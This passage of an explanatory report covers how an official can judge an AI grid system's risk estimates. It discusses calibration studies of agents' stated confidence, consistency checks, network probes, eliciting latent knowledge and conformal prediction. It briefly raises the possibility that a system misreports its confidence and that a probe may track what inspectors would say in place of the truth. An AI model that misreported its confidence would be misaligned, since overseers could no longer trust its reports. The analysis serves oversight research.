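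The guarantee gives similar figures. If a system has a failure rate of 10% and the true risk is 1%, keeping the error to at most one percentage point takes 110 operations. Each operation adds two steps to the goal, so an official who wants to tell 1% from the break-even risk of 2% needs a system that stays competent over a goal of 221 steps. Richens and colleagues acknowledge that an agent need not have learned the rarest events at all if its failure rate is above zero or the length of its goals is limited.

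The theorem also assumes that the agent can see the complete state of its surroundings, that the rules never change, and that every state can be reached from every other. A power grid doesn't fully meet any of these assumptions. For example, a faulty relay may go undetected until it trips. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026), a follow-up, claims the result for agents that see only part of the state.

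Failure to recover an accurate model doesn't prove that the system lacks one, because it could model the grid exactly but plan too badly for its choices to show this. Recovering an accurate model also doesn't prove that the system uses one when it plans. Richens and colleagues claim only that the system's choices contain the information.

### New settings

The official mostly wants to know what the system will do on an evening unlike any before. If people have already watched the system in every kind of changed surroundings, as Richens and Everitt assume, they can work out its model of those changes from its choices. Usually people have watched it only in ordinary conditions. In *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025) ask how well its behaviour in new conditions can be predicted from those observations. They assume that the system always picks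 the best action according to its own model, and that the model is exactly right about what each action does in the conditions where people have observed the system.

Their example is a medical AI that chooses between two treatments. Blood pressure, which is either high or low, also affects recovery. The AI now has to treat patients who take a second drug that fixes their blood pressure at one level. Of the earlier patients, 40% had that level naturally. Both models below fit everything observed so far.

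| | Recovery with treatment 0 | Recovery with treatment 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier patients (both models) | 40% | 60% |
| Patients on the second drug, first model | 20% | 80% |
| Patients on the second drug, second model | 80% | 40% |

The AI will give the new patients treatment 1 if it has learned the first model and treatment 0 if it has learned the second. The observations don't distinguish the models because they don't show what would have happened to the other 60% of patients if something had changed their blood pressure.

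The observer can sometimes rule out a choice. Suppose 90 of every 100 earlier patients already had the blood pressure that the drug produces. Treatment 1 cured 80 of those 90, while treatment 0 cured 30. In the worst case for treatment 1, it cures none of the other ten and treatment 0 cures them all. Treatment 1 still cures 80 patients and treatment 0 only 40, so a competent AI won't choose treatment 0. Bellot and colleagues derive a general condition of this kind and prove that if it isn't met, some model that fits the observations would lead the AI to make the opposite choice.

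Bellot and colleagues also relax their assumptions. In the original example, the AI could believe that treatment 1 cures up to 40 fewer of every 100 new patients than treatment 0. If its model of the earlier patients may be slightly wrong, the figure rises to 55. If the AI has learned to value its own idea of health, and that idea agrees with the official measure for at least 90% of the patients the measure counts as healthy, the figure rises to 64. If nobody knows how the AI's idea of health relates to the official measure, the figure rises to 100, and observers can learn nothing from the AI's behaviour about what it will do. The same happens if the AI learns that something has changed but not how.

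What the grid official can infer about the system's plans for a crowded evening depends on how that evening differs from past ones. If half of the earlier evenings had crowds nearly as large, the system's past choices may rule out some plans. If the crowd is twice as large as any before, those choices may rule out none, even if the system has behaved perfectly for five years. Testing the system in several altered settings narrows the possibilities, and Bellot and colleagues prove that an extra setting never widens them, provided the system's model is accurate there too.

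### Models that explain the behaviour but not the grid

An observer who assumes that an agent is competent can always build a model in which the agent is competent. Suppose the grid system never buys reserve power, although the risk of a blackout is 5% and the reserve would be worth its price at any risk above 1%. An observer who sees only the system's choices and assumes it is competent would naturally conclude that the risk is below 1%.

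Lu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *World Models in Pieces*, prove a general version of this. If an agent does badly at a set of goals, there is a false model of its surroundings in which the same behaviour counts as good. They construct such a model and calculate a minimum for how wrong it is. Suppose the best possible agent would achieve certain ten-step goals 80% of the time, and the agent being studied achieves them less than 40% of the time. The model they construct, which makes this agent look as if it has a failure rate of only 10%, gets at least one probability wrong by more than 1.6 percentage points. An error of that size would hardly matter for a coin toss, but it could easily reverse the decision on the grid plan. Other models that explain the behaviour must also be wrong somewhere, but the guaranteed error in any one probability is smaller because they can spread the error over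 many possible results.

Lu and colleagues doubt that any real agent fully satisfies the competence assumption. They prove that, for any fixed limit on the failure rate, an imperfect agent of a certain simple type will exceed it on some sufficiently long goal. Agents know some parts of their surroundings well and others hardly at all, so Lu and colleagues certify each transition (one possible result of one action in one state) separately. They give the agent either-or goals that depend only on that transition, and certify the transition if the agent's choices fit its true probability. For a 1% risk, 100 operations and a failure rate of 1%, this lowers the guaranteed maximum error from about one percentage point to about half a point.

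In one experiment, agents had to cross a maze with 625 positions. When the researchers placed a key and a door at certified transitions, the agents usually fetched the key and opened the door by nearly the shortest route. The agents often got stuck in loops when the researchers instead placed a pen and paper at transitions that had failed certification. These agents planned with an explicit model built from their own limited experience, so there was certainly a model to find. A language model may not have such a model.

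The drawback of the certificate is that the tester must know the true probability, or have a very good estimate of it, before the test begins. An official who already knew the true risk of a blackout wouldn't need the system's estimate. Certification is more useful for ordinary parts of the grid, such as switches and relays that engineers have tested thousands of times. It can show which of these parts the system models soundly, and the official can then prefer plans that depend only on those.

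### A recovered belief can be false

Richens and colleagues describe a version of their theorem that assumes only that the agent's choices are nearly the best ones according to its own model. The agent doesn't have to be good at achieving goals in the real world. Asking the same questions then recovers that model, whether or not it is accurate.

Suppose the grid system believes that a switching operation trips a relay 1% of the time, when the true figure is 5%. When asked about 100 operations, it switches from B to A at k = 1, which implies a belief between about 0.7% and 1.7%. The test therefore measures its operative confidence well. If the system had reported 1% but believed 5%, it would have switched at k = 5, and the official would have caught the false report. An investigator could use the same test to find out what the system foresaw before a blackout, provided it was pursuing the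 goals it was given.

But the switch at k = 1 doesn't show how often the relay really trips. The original theorem bounds the distance to the true probability, but it assumes a low failure rate in the real world, which nobody can establish without watching the system succeed or fail. A low failure rate on other goals isn't enough, because the system may know the parts of the grid involved in those goals much better.

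To check the belief, engineers could let the system pursue one of the goals on a test bench. Asked to choose between at most two trips in 100 operations and more than two, it would pick the first. If its estimate of a 1% chance of a trip per operation is right, it will succeed 92% of the time. If the true figure is 5%, it will succeed only 12% of the time, so a single run of 100 operations is strong evidence. The official can work out the belief from a few hundred answers by a frozen copy, but checking it takes 100 real operations. Engineers can do that with a relay in an afternoon, but the same check on the grid plan would put the whole city at risk 100 times.

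## Do stated confidence, consistency checks or internal signals show how accurate a system is?

The official can ask the system how confident it is, compare its answers to related questions, or read the numbers inside the network if the developer allows it. These methods are much easier than testing the system's beliefs on a real grid, and none of them requires waiting for a blackout. Researchers have mostly tried them on programming and public events, where they could find out later whether the system was right.

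### How well stated confidence matches results

In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) gave three AI models 100 programming tasks, most of which required changes to several files. A separate agent running on the same model then read the finished code, without test results, and estimated the chance that it worked.

| Model | Tasks solved | Average estimate after reading the code | Ranking accuracy after reading the code | Ranking accuracy before the attempt |
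|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 35% | 73% | 58% | 62% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 22% | 77% | 51% | 53% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 27% | 61% | 55% | 64% |

Ranking accuracy is the chance that a randomly chosen success received a higher estimate than a randomly chosen failure, so guessing gives 50%. The last column is for agents that saw only the task and the existing code. They ranked the tasks slightly better than agents that had also read the solution, but with 100 tasks, any one of these differences could be luck. Kaddour and colleagues suggest that a plausible solution distracts the reviewer from how hard the task is. In one case, the estimated chance of success rose from 45% before the attempt to 82% after it, but the code failed.

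Overconfidence is easier to correct than poor ranking, as with Clara's exaggerated forecasts. For GPT-5.2-Codex, a simple correction fitted to the results reduced the calibration error from 42 percentage points to 1. But the correction doesn't change how the estimates rank the tasks, which is barely better than chance. The corrected estimates are therefore much like Anna's, and the official mostly learns from them that about one task in three succeeds.

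Asking the reviewers to look for bugs also made them less confident. GPT's estimates fell by 11 points for code that worked and 12 points for code that didn't, so the instruction didn't help it tell them apart. Gemini's fell by 5 and 18 points and Claude's by 8 and 16, which suggests that they found some real bugs, but neither result was statistically significant.

Doubts that arise during the work can be just as uninformative. Claude's average confidence estimate fell from 58% a quarter of the way through its attempts to 17% three quarters of the way through, and it fell by about as much in successful attempts as in failed ones. An operator who stopped every attempt once confidence dropped would have stopped some that went on to succeed.

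Agreement between models wasn't a sign of accuracy either. Before the attempts, all three models agreed in 87% of cases on whether the task would succeed, but only 13% of those shared predictions were right. The models all tended to predict success on tasks they usually failed.

Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, asked 15 models, up to GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, how confident they were after finishing tasks from two benchmarks. Recent models were noticeably better calibrated than earlier ones. They were also better at telling successes from failures on τ-bench, a simulation of customer service, but not on GAIA, which requires web browsing and multi-step reasoning. Some of the newest models were worse at this on GAIA than earlier ones.

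Some of the apparent overconfidence in such studies comes from grading errors. Other researchers had found errors in 24 of the 50 airline tasks in τ-bench, so an agent could solve a task, say it was confident, and lose marks because the answer key was wrong. When Rabanser and colleagues kept only the other 26 tasks, the models' measured calibration improved. An official who grades a system's confidence therefore needs many reliably graded outcomes.

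Agents seem to be poor at judging how stable their own conclusions are. In *Sanity Checks for Agentic Data Science*, Rewolinski, Zane and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5.2-Codex analyse 11 datasets and answer a yes-or-no question about each on a scale from 0 to 100. It repeated each analysis 100 times with small changes that shouldn't affect the conclusion, such as adding irrelevant columns. A supervising agent then read each analysis and estimated how many of 100 reruns would give a more positive answer.

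The correlation between these estimates and the rate in the actual reruns was 0.34. When the researchers shuffled the data to remove any real relationships, the correlation fell to 0.18. Most of the estimates lay between 30 and 70 whatever the true rate was. This experiment measures whether the agent can predict its own variability, not whether it is right, since an agent could reach the same wrong conclusion every time. But if an agent can't tell a stable conclusion from a fluke, the official has little reason to rely on its confidence in either.

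None of these studies tested probabilities as small as the grid system's 1%. For the programming agents, which succeeded between 22% and 35% of the time, a calibration error of five percentage points would have been excellent. The same error would be far too large for the grid plan, which breaks even at a risk of 2%.

### Training for calibration

Developers can train a model to state its confidence more accurately. The usual way to train a reasoning model is to reward right answers and nothing else, which gives it no reason to admit doubt. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025) adds a Brier score for the confidence that the model states with each answer. If p is the chance that the answer is right, c is the stated confidence and a right answer earns one point, the expected reward is

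p − [(c − p)² + p(1 − p)] = p² − (c − p)²

The model does best by stating c = p, which gives it a reward of p². This reward grows with p, so the model still gains by finding better answers.

The proof in *Beyond Binary Rewards* requires a scoring rule whose penalty has a limit. The logarithmic score has no such limit, so a model can sometimes do better by giving an answer it knows is wrong. For example, an answer with a 30% chance of being right scores 0.3 − 0.61 = −0.31 on average, even if the model states its confidence honestly, while a deliberately wrong answer with 0% confidence scores zero. Under the Brier score, whose penalty is limited, the honest attempt averages 0.09 and the deliberate mistake still scores zero.

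*Beyond Binary Rewards* reports that its method substantially improved calibration without much loss of accuracy, including on kinds of questions outside the training data. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) tested five methods of this type, including that one, by training models on mathematics and evaluating them on both mathematics and other subjects. All five methods did better when the models were first fine-tuned for calibration, so the results depend partly on how a model expresses confidence before the main training.

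These results are about single answers, but an agent that takes dozens of steps has to predict whether the whole attempt will succeed. Hathidara (2026), in *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*, trained a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, to make this prediction. The model stated its confidence at every step of ALFWorld, a text game about household chores, and the training scored each statement against the outcome of the attempt.

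The calibration error fell from 0.42 to between 0.05 and 0.12, but much of the improvement came from learning how often the agent fails. About 20% of attempts succeeded, but failed attempts ran much longer, so only 5.7% of all steps came from successful attempts. Predicting a 5.7% chance of success at every step would give almost no calibration error and a Brier score of 0.054. The trained agents scored between 0.044 and 0.054, depending on the training version, so some were hardly better than this constant prediction.

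The early steps are more informative, because later on an attempt's length alone suggests that it will fail. At the first three steps, ranking accuracy rose from 69% to between 74% and 79%. Hathidara then compared successful and failed attempts at the same task and found no reliable improvement. The agent could identify earlier which tasks it would fail, but it still couldn't tell successful attempts at a task from failed ones. A grid system with the same skill might identify crowded evenings as dangerous without being able to predict which plan for a crowded evening is safe.

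Hathidara repeated the training in a second game, TextWorld, where the agent did become better at telling attempts at the same task apart during the first few steps. This shows that the method can work in more than one game, but not that the skill carries over between games, because the agent received new training in the second. An agent that has mostly learned how often it fails would give wrong estimates on tasks with a different success rate. If it learned to say 20% where it succeeds one time in five, it would be badly underconfident at a task where it succeeds four times in five.

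There is therefore better evidence that calibration carries over to new questions than to new kinds of action. Training also requires outcomes, and the city has too few blackouts to train on. The system could be trained on overloads, which are more common, but as with pooled records, good calibration on overloads might not extend to blackouts.

### Checking the answers against each other

Consistency checks can reveal some errors without any data on outcomes. In one conversation, the official asks a copy of the system for the chance that the plan causes a blackout and gets 1%. In another, the official asks for the chance that it doesn't and gets 96%. The two probabilities must sum to 100%, so the second answer implies a 4% risk. The plan would gain €1 million on average at a 1% risk but lose €2 million at 4%. The official therefore knows before the evening begins that at least one of the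 figures is wrong by 1.5 percentage points or more.

Inconsistent probabilities would also lose money for anyone who bet on them. If the system sold one ticket for €1 that pays €100 after a blackout, and another for €96 that pays €100 after a quiet evening, a buyer could take both for €97 and collect €100 whatever happened. The mathematician Bruno de Finetti proved that probabilities avoid a sure loss of this kind if and only if they follow the laws of probability. *Revealed Rationality* (2026) uses this theorem to build tests for language models that work without knowing the right answers.

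Other checks follow from the same laws. A blackout that reaches a hospital can't be more likely than a blackout. The chance that a line overloads, multiplied by the chance that a relay fails if the line overloads, must equal the chance that both happen.

Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024), in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, applied ten checks to language models of that year, such as GPT-4o and o1-mini. They measured each inconsistency by the profit a trader could guarantee by betting against the forecasts. On this measure, forecasts of 50% for an event and 60% for its opposite score about 0.01. Forecasts of 1% and 89% also add up to ten points away from 100%, but they score 0.057 because the measure gives more weight to errors near 0% and 100%. This weighting suits the official, for whom the difference between 1% and 4% is large. In more than half of the tests with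 an event and its opposite, o1-mini's forecasts were at least as inconsistent as the 50% and 60% pair.

Paleka and colleagues then asked whether the more consistent forecasters were also more accurate. In the table, a positive correlation means that they were.

| Check | Correlation with Brier score, questions from forecasting platforms | Correlation with Brier score, questions from news articles | Does always saying 50% pass? |
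|---|---|---|---|
| An event and its opposite sum to 100% | 0.60 | −0.36 | Yes |
| An event is no likelier than anything it implies | 0.51 | 0.21 | Yes |
| The chance of a joint event fits the chances of its parts | 0.68 | 0.54 | Yes |
| The chance of A times the chance of B given A equals the chance of both | 0.92 | 0.71 | No |
| All ten checks together | 0.62 | 0.49 | No |

A forecaster that answers 50% to every yes-or-no question passes the first check perfectly, though its answers give no information about outcomes. It passes seven of the ten checks in all, including the rule about joint events, since 50% is no more than 50%. It fails the check in the fourth row, because half of 50% is 25%, not 50%. That check was the best guide to accuracy on the platform questions and the second best on the news questions, with 0.71 against 0.75 for a version of the same check with three events. This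 may be because passing such checks requires some information about how events are connected.

The correlations may partly reflect general ability, since better models tend to be both more consistent and more accurate. The models' error rates on a general knowledge exam correlated with their Brier scores at 0.55 and 0.38, not far below the correlations for the ten checks together. A second measure of inconsistency correlated more strongly, at 0.85 and 0.66. The comparison covers only a small group of forecasters, so it doesn't show how well the checks would work on newer ones.

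A stronger test is to make a forecaster more consistent and see whether it becomes more accurate. Paleka and colleagues did this with GPT-4o-mini by asking it related questions and adjusting its answers to make them more consistent. Its forecasts improved on the consistency checks used for the adjustment, but not reliably on other checks, and they didn't reliably become more accurate.

Yuan, Alur and colleagues (2026), in *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts*, had more success with GPT-5.1. Although the model could search the news, its forecasts were still badly inconsistent. The probabilities it gave for an event and its opposite typically added up to about 22 percentage points more or less than 100%. When three or more outcomes covered every possibility, the total was typically off by about 47 points.

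Yuan and colleagues compared several ways of repairing the forecasts.

| Repair | Change in Brier score (lower is better) | Reduction in errors of the totals |
|---|---|---|
| Move to the nearest consistent figures | −2.8% | 100% |
| Ask a language model to reconcile them, without training | +4.0% | 100% |
| Average ten separate forecasts | −6.6% | 42% |
| Train a model to reconcile them | −9.3% | 86% |

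The first two methods produced perfectly consistent forecasts, but one improved the original forecasts and the other made them worse. The most accurate forecasts still contained some inconsistencies.

An example from the paper shows why consistency alone can't determine which figure to change. A forecaster gives a candidate a 40% chance of winning by at least one point and a 50% chance of winning by at least five. These can't both be right, because any win by five points is also a win by at least one. The nearest consistent answer is 45% for both. If the true chances are 50% and 40%, this change improves both forecasts. If they are 40% and 30%, the first forecast was already right and the change makes it less accurate.

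The best method trained a small model to read the reasoning behind each forecast as well as the numbers. Without the reasoning, the improvement in the Brier score shrank from 9.3% to 2.7%. Most of the gain therefore seems to come from combining evidence that GPT-5.1 found while answering different questions, and the inconsistencies showed where there was such evidence to combine.

*From Prompts to Posteriors* (2026) distinguishes answers given in separate conversations from answers given together in one. A consistency check is easier to pass in a single conversation, because the model can subtract its first answer from 100%. The official would learn more by asking each question in a separate conversation.

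A system could pass every possible consistency check and still be wrong about the grid. One system might give an overload a 5% chance and a relay failure during an overload a 20% chance, so the chance of both is 1%. Another might say 10% and 50%, so the chance of both is 5%. Both sets of figures obey the laws of probability, and only evidence about lines and relays can show which is closer to the truth. Finding an inconsistency proves that a system has made an error of at least a certain size, but passing the checks doesn't show that its errors are small.

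### Reading the probabilities inside the network

A system may have reason to misreport its confidence, so an outsider might prefer a signal that doesn't depend on what the system reports. The easiest one to read is the probability that a language model gives to each possible next word. The official could ask whether the plan will cause a blackout and look at the probabilities for the first word of the answer. If "yes" has a probability of 2% and "no" has 90%, then "yes" has 2/92, or about 2.2%, of the combined probability of the two answers.

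The probability a model assigns to an answer can contain information that its stated confidence leaves out. In *Proxy Confidence*, Zhao, Pandey and Misra (2026) used Qwen3-32B to judge whether actions proposed by AI agents were correct. When they read the model's probability for "yes" instead of asking it for a number from 0 to 100, its ranking accuracy rose by 9 to 18 percentage points on five of six datasets. The model and the content of the question were the same, so the stated number must have left out some of what the network had computed.

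But the probability of a word isn't the probability of an event. If a system gives a 90% probability to "1%" as the next thing it writes, the 90% is the probability of writing that figure, not of the event. Word probabilities can also be less coherent than stated ones. *Beyond Calibration* (2026) tested the model Qwen3.8-27B on statements and their opposites, whose probabilities must sum to 1. The sum was off by 0.293 when the probabilities were read from the probability of the first word, and by 0.122 when the model stated a figure.

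Training can also make an internal signal misleading. Before Hathidara trained the small agent on recorded games, the spread of its word probabilities predicted success better than its stated confidence did in all three games tested. After training, the probabilities were far more concentrated on particular words, and in two of the games they were more concentrated at steps that led to failure, so an official relying on the old signal would have trusted the wrong steps. Any such signal needs to be tested again after each update.

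### Borrowing a second model's probabilities

The companies that sell the most capable models usually hide these probabilities from customers. Zhao and colleagues instead give the agent's proposed action to a second, openly available model, along with the same customer request and list of tools the agent had, and read that model's probabilities. The second model can give a yes or no on the action as a whole. It can also give the probability of each detail, such as the amount of a refund, with and without the customer's request. A detail is suspicious if the request makes it no more likely.

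Zhao and colleagues compared the second model's verdict with the agent's own stated confidence on 139 solutions to hard programming problems. With a large model as the judge, the verdict had a ranking accuracy of 82.5%, compared with 59.8% for stated confidence. In a wider comparison with a small judge, on five datasets with 2,439 actions, the verdict's advantage was only 2.2 percentage points. The method therefore helped most on difficult code, where the agent was often confident and wrong.

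Another common test is to run the agent several times and see whether it repeats its answer. Two of the agents gave the same answer in 94% to 96% of reruns, so agreement did little to distinguish right answers from wrong ones, and the second model did clearly better. For agents whose answers varied more, agreement worked about as well as the second model but cost several times as much.

An operator could use the scores to decide which actions a person should check. When Zhao and colleagues sent the lowest-scoring half for review, the accuracy of the remaining half was 5 to 30 percentage points above the average. The method failed on a customer service benchmark where most mistakes were omissions. A second model can check a refund that the agent proposes, but it is much harder to notice that the agent should have proposed one. A grid plan that omits the purchase of reserve power would raise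 the same difficulty.

High accuracy at ranking plans shows the official that risky plans tend to score worse than safe ones, but not whether a given score means a risk of 1% or 5%. Converting scores into probabilities requires a record of outcomes, which is hard to build because blackouts are rare.

A second model's rating also reflects only its own assessment of the plan. It may miss the same problems as the first model or, like the engineering simulator, rate a good plan too low because it lacks information the first model has.

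### Probes

Researchers who have access to the whole network can look for a belief directly. They show the model many statements that people have labelled true or false, and record the activity of the network on each one as a list of numbers, h. They then fit a weight for each number so that the formula

probability that the statement is true = 1 / (1 + e^−(w·h + b))

matches the labels as closely as possible, where w is the list of weights and b is a constant. The fitted formula is a probe. Applied to the activity that a new statement produces, it gives a probability without asking the model anything.

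Researchers can also fit a probe without labels. Collin Burns and colleagues did this in 2022 with the first of the consistency checks, which searches for weights that give a statement and its opposite probabilities that sum to 1. A probe that always gave 50% would satisfy this, so they added a penalty that pushes one of the two probabilities towards zero.

The two conditions rule out the lazy forecaster, but many properties other than truth satisfy them. For example, negating a statement also flips whether the engineering manual endorses it and whether most people believe it. Consistency alone doesn't show which of these properties the method has found. Even if the method has found truth, the sign may be reversed, so someone needs a few labelled examples to learn which end means "true".

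The probabilities that probes produce can also be inconsistent. *Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models* (2026) tested belief estimates from one type of probe against four coherence rules, and at most 0.206% of cases satisfied all four. The test allowed discrepancies of only one part in 100 million, which almost any noisy measurement would exceed, so the low pass rate shows little about how large the errors were. But it does mean an official shouldn't treat a probe's output as a ready-to-use probability.

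### Eliciting latent knowledge

The labels cause a deeper problem when the system has information that people lack. In 2021 Paul Christiano and two colleagues gave the name "eliciting latent knowledge" to the problem of getting a system to reveal such information when nobody can check the answer.

Suppose engineers inspect 1,000 relays and use the results to train a probe that detects faults from the grid system's internal activity. The inspection misses one kind of crack, present in 20 of the relays. The grid system has learned to recognise these cracks from small irregularities in the current. It has also processed thousands of inspection reports, so it can predict what an inspector would conclude. Its network therefore contains two signals that a probe could pick up, one for whether a relay is faulty and one for whether an inspector would say it is.

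| Relays | True condition | Label from the inspection | Probe that reads the condition | Probe that reads what inspectors would conclude |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 900 | Sound | Sound | Sound | Sound |
| 80 | Faulty | Faulty | Faulty | Faulty |
| 20 | Faulty | Sound | Faulty | Sound |

The probe that reads the true condition matches 98% of the labels, and the other probe matches all of them, so a developer who kept the one with the better fit would choose the wrong probe. Inspecting another 10,000 relays in the same way would make that choice look safer without correcting it.

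If the engineers removed every relay they had doubts about and trained only on cases they were sure of, both probes would fit the training data perfectly, so the data would give no reason to prefer either. The probes would differ only on relays that the inspectors misjudged, and those are the cases where the official wanted to know what information the system had.

A probe might still pick up the right signal, because a network may represent the condition of a relay more simply than it represents an inspector's opinion of it. A simple probe would then tend to find the condition first. But nobody can count on this for every fact that matters, and it may be least likely for a system trained mainly on what people write.

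Engineers could test a probe by cracking 50 relays in a way that the inspection misses, keeping the list secret, and checking whether the probe marks them as faulty. A probe that tracks inspectors' opinions would mark all 50 as sound. The test gives good evidence about whether the probe detects cracks and other faults that affect the network's activity in a similar way. It gives weaker evidence about faults that no engineer has thought of, because nobody knows how to plant those.

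A probe that passed would tell the official what the system believes about the relays, but that belief could still be wrong.

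## How should an action be judged while the precision behind it is unknown?

The grid plan saves €2 million and is worth approving if its risk of causing a €100 million blackout is below 2%. The system estimates the risk at 1%, and the official can't confirm that figure before the evening begins. The official can still correct the figure from outside, use a decision rule that works for a range of figures, or change the plan so that the figure matters less.

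### Correcting the figure from outside

As with Clara's exaggerated forecasts, the official can replace the stated figure with the observed one. If the system gave 200 earlier plans a 1% risk of blackout and six of them caused one, the official should read tonight's 1% as 3% and reject the plan. This works however the system produces its forecasts, as long as tonight's plan resembles the earlier ones. But six blackouts in 200 plans is a small sample, and a true risk anywhere from about 1.1% to 6.4% would fit it reasonably well.

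If there have been no blackouts, the official can fall back on the earlier test of 150 clean evenings. Passing it would rule out a 2% risk with 95% confidence, but most systems that are accurate would fail. The table compares this test with two alternatives.

| Requirement | Chance that a system with a 1% risk passes | Chance that a system with a 5% risk passes |
|---|---|---|
| 49 clean evenings | 61% | 8% |
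| 150 clean evenings | 22% | 0.05% |
| At most 5 blackouts in 525 evenings | 57% | Almost zero |

The first requirement suits an official who cares only about average cost. If the official initially treats every risk from 0% to 100% as equally likely, the estimated risk after n clean evenings is 1/(n + 2), which falls below 2% after 49 evenings. The last requirement gives the same 95% confidence as 150 clean evenings and rejects fewer accurate systems, but the city must be willing to pay for five blackouts. If the true risk is 5%, the sixth blackout would come after about 120 evenings on average, by which time the city would have lost about €360 million.

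### Guaranteed error rates

Conformal prediction is a statistical method that puts ranges with a guaranteed error rate around any forecaster's predictions. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) describes it as requiring no assumptions about the model and very few about the data. Angelopoulos and Bates (2021) explain the procedure in *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification*. The official could apply it to the system's forecasts of the peak load on a power line.

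Suppose the official has the system's forecasts and the actual loads for 99 past evenings. The official sorts the 99 errors by size and takes the 90th smallest, say 12 megawatts. If tonight's forecast is 480 megawatts, the official's range is 468 to 492. Ranges made this way contain the actual load at least 90% of the time.

If tonight is a random draw from the same conditions as the other 99 evenings, its error is equally likely to have any rank among the 100. The guarantee follows because tonight's error then has a 90% chance of being among the 90 smallest, in which case it is no larger than 12 megawatts. With n evenings and an allowed error rate of α, the official takes the error ranked (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up. The guarantee holds even with a poor forecaster, but the range is then too wide to be useful.

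Strict guarantees need long records. A 99% guarantee requires at least 99 evenings and a 99.9% guarantee at least 999, because with fewer the formula requires an error larger than any on record. The guaranteed rate is also an average over all the records the official might have collected. For a 90% guarantee based on 99 evenings, the true rate for one particular record will usually be between about 85% and 94%. Angelopoulos and Bates suggest using about 1,000 cases, which narrows the range to between 88% and 92%.

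The method is less useful for predicting the blackout itself. If blackouts follow 1% of plans, predicting "no blackout" every evening is right 99% of the time and meets a 99% guarantee without using any information about the plan. The official would learn more from a predicted range for the load, because they could compare its upper end with the line's capacity.

The guarantee also doesn't apply to tonight in particular. One evening in ten has a big crowd, so the ranges could be right on every ordinary evening, wrong on every crowded one, and still be right 90% of the time. *Audited Conformal Prediction for Classification under Unknown Distribution Shift* (2026) warns that a method can reach its 90% by succeeding on familiar cases while failing on unfamiliar ones.

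*The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference* (Barber, Candès and colleagues, 2019) explains why a stronger guarantee is hard to get. If conditions can vary continuously, a method that guarantees its ranges will contain the outcome 90% of the time in every exact set of conditions, without further assumptions, must give ranges that are infinitely wide on average. No past evening matches tonight exactly, so the data can't rule out a sudden change in the grid's behaviour at tonight's exact conditions.

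Settling for a weaker guarantee helps surprisingly little. Barber and colleagues consider a 95% guarantee for every group that makes up at least 10% of cases. An ordinary 99.5% guarantee achieves this, because even if all the errors fell in one such group, they would affect only 5% of it. But the resulting ranges are very wide, and they prove that no method can make them much narrower. Choosing a few groups in advance and calibrating each one separately is more practical. For crowded evenings, a 90% guarantee requires data from at least nine such evenings, and with exactly nine the official has to base the range on the largest error.

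All of these guarantees assume that conditions stay the same. *Conformal Prediction for Early Stopping in Mixed Integer Optimization* (2026) proves a limit on how far a guarantee can fall if they change. If no event's probability has shifted by more than five percentage points, a 90% guarantee falls to 85% at worst. But if tonight's crowd is twice as large as any on record, the probability of such a crowd has gone from zero to 100%, and the theorem gives no guarantee.

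The damage from changed conditions is hard to predict. Lee (2026), in *Diagnosing Conformal Prediction Failures Under Distribution Shift*, applied conformal prediction to eight supply-chain tasks, with a target success rate of 90%. Lee calibrated the method on data from the first months of the COVID-19 pandemic and tested it on later data. The success rate fell by 0.1 percentage points on one task and by more than 70 points on three others. Standard tests for changed conditions flagged all eight tasks, so they couldn't show which ones would fail. A model's dependence on a single input was a better warning sign, but a much weaker one for neural networks than for the type of model Lee mainly studied.

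The official's own decisions can also change the conditions. *Distributed Interactive Conformal Prediction for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) notes that a guarantee may fail once a controller adjusts its safety margins, because the new behaviour produces different errors. If the official lets the system load lines more heavily because its past errors were small, the system will choose different plans, and its past errors may be a poor guide to the errors in those plans.

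### Deciding with a range of risks

After these corrections, the official may have a range of plausible risks instead of a single figure, and could use one of several rules to decide. Under the worst-case rule, the official chooses the option whose worst result is best. Under minimax regret, the official chooses the option with the smallest maximum shortfall from the best choice in hindsight. Under expected value, the official chooses the option with the best average result, which requires a probability for each value in the range.

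Rejecting the plan gains and loses nothing, so the official can compare the rules as follows, in millions of euros.

| Plausible risk | Worst result if approved | Largest regret if approved | Largest regret if rejected | Average result if approved, all values equally likely |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% to 5% | −3.0 | 3.0 | 1.5 | −0.75 |
| 0.5% to 3% | −1.0 | 1.0 | 1.5 | +0.25 |
| 0.5% to 1.5% | +0.5 | 0 | 1.5 | +1.0 |

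All three rules reject the plan for the first range and approve it for the last. For the middle range, only the worst-case rule rejects it. Minimax regret and this average always give the same result for the plan because its value falls steadily as the risk rises, which makes both rules depend only on the midpoint of the range. A different prior can reverse the average's result, as it did earlier for the first range when each doubling of the risk was equally likely.

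Expected value suits a city that runs many such plans and can absorb the loss from an occasional blackout. The worst-case rule makes more sense if a single €100 million loss would be ruinous. But it depends entirely on the top of the range, which is usually the part the official knows least about. An official who can't rule out a 10% risk would have to reject the plan even if almost all the evidence pointed to 0.5%.

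Rejecting a plan isn't always safe either. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) points out that risk managers often have to work with imprecise and disputed probabilities, because doing nothing also has risks. Suppose the risk of a blackout tonight is 4% under the present routing and between 0.5% and 5% under the plan. The expected cost is €4 million for the present routing and at most €3 million for the plan, after its savings. All three rules then approve the plan, even though nobody knows its exact risk.

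### When the analysis itself may be wrong

For very small stated risks, the possibility of a mistake in the analysis can matter more than the stated figure. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, point out that a risk report gives the probability of a disaster only on the assumption that its own argument is sound. The full probability is

P(disaster) = P(disaster if sound) × P(sound) + P(disaster if flawed) × P(flawed)

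In their example, a report puts the risk of a catastrophe at one in a billion. If the report's argument has a one in a thousand chance of being flawed, and a flawed argument would leave a one in a thousand chance of catastrophe, the total probability of catastrophe is just over one in a million. That is about a thousand times the reported figure, and almost all of it comes from the possibility of a flaw.

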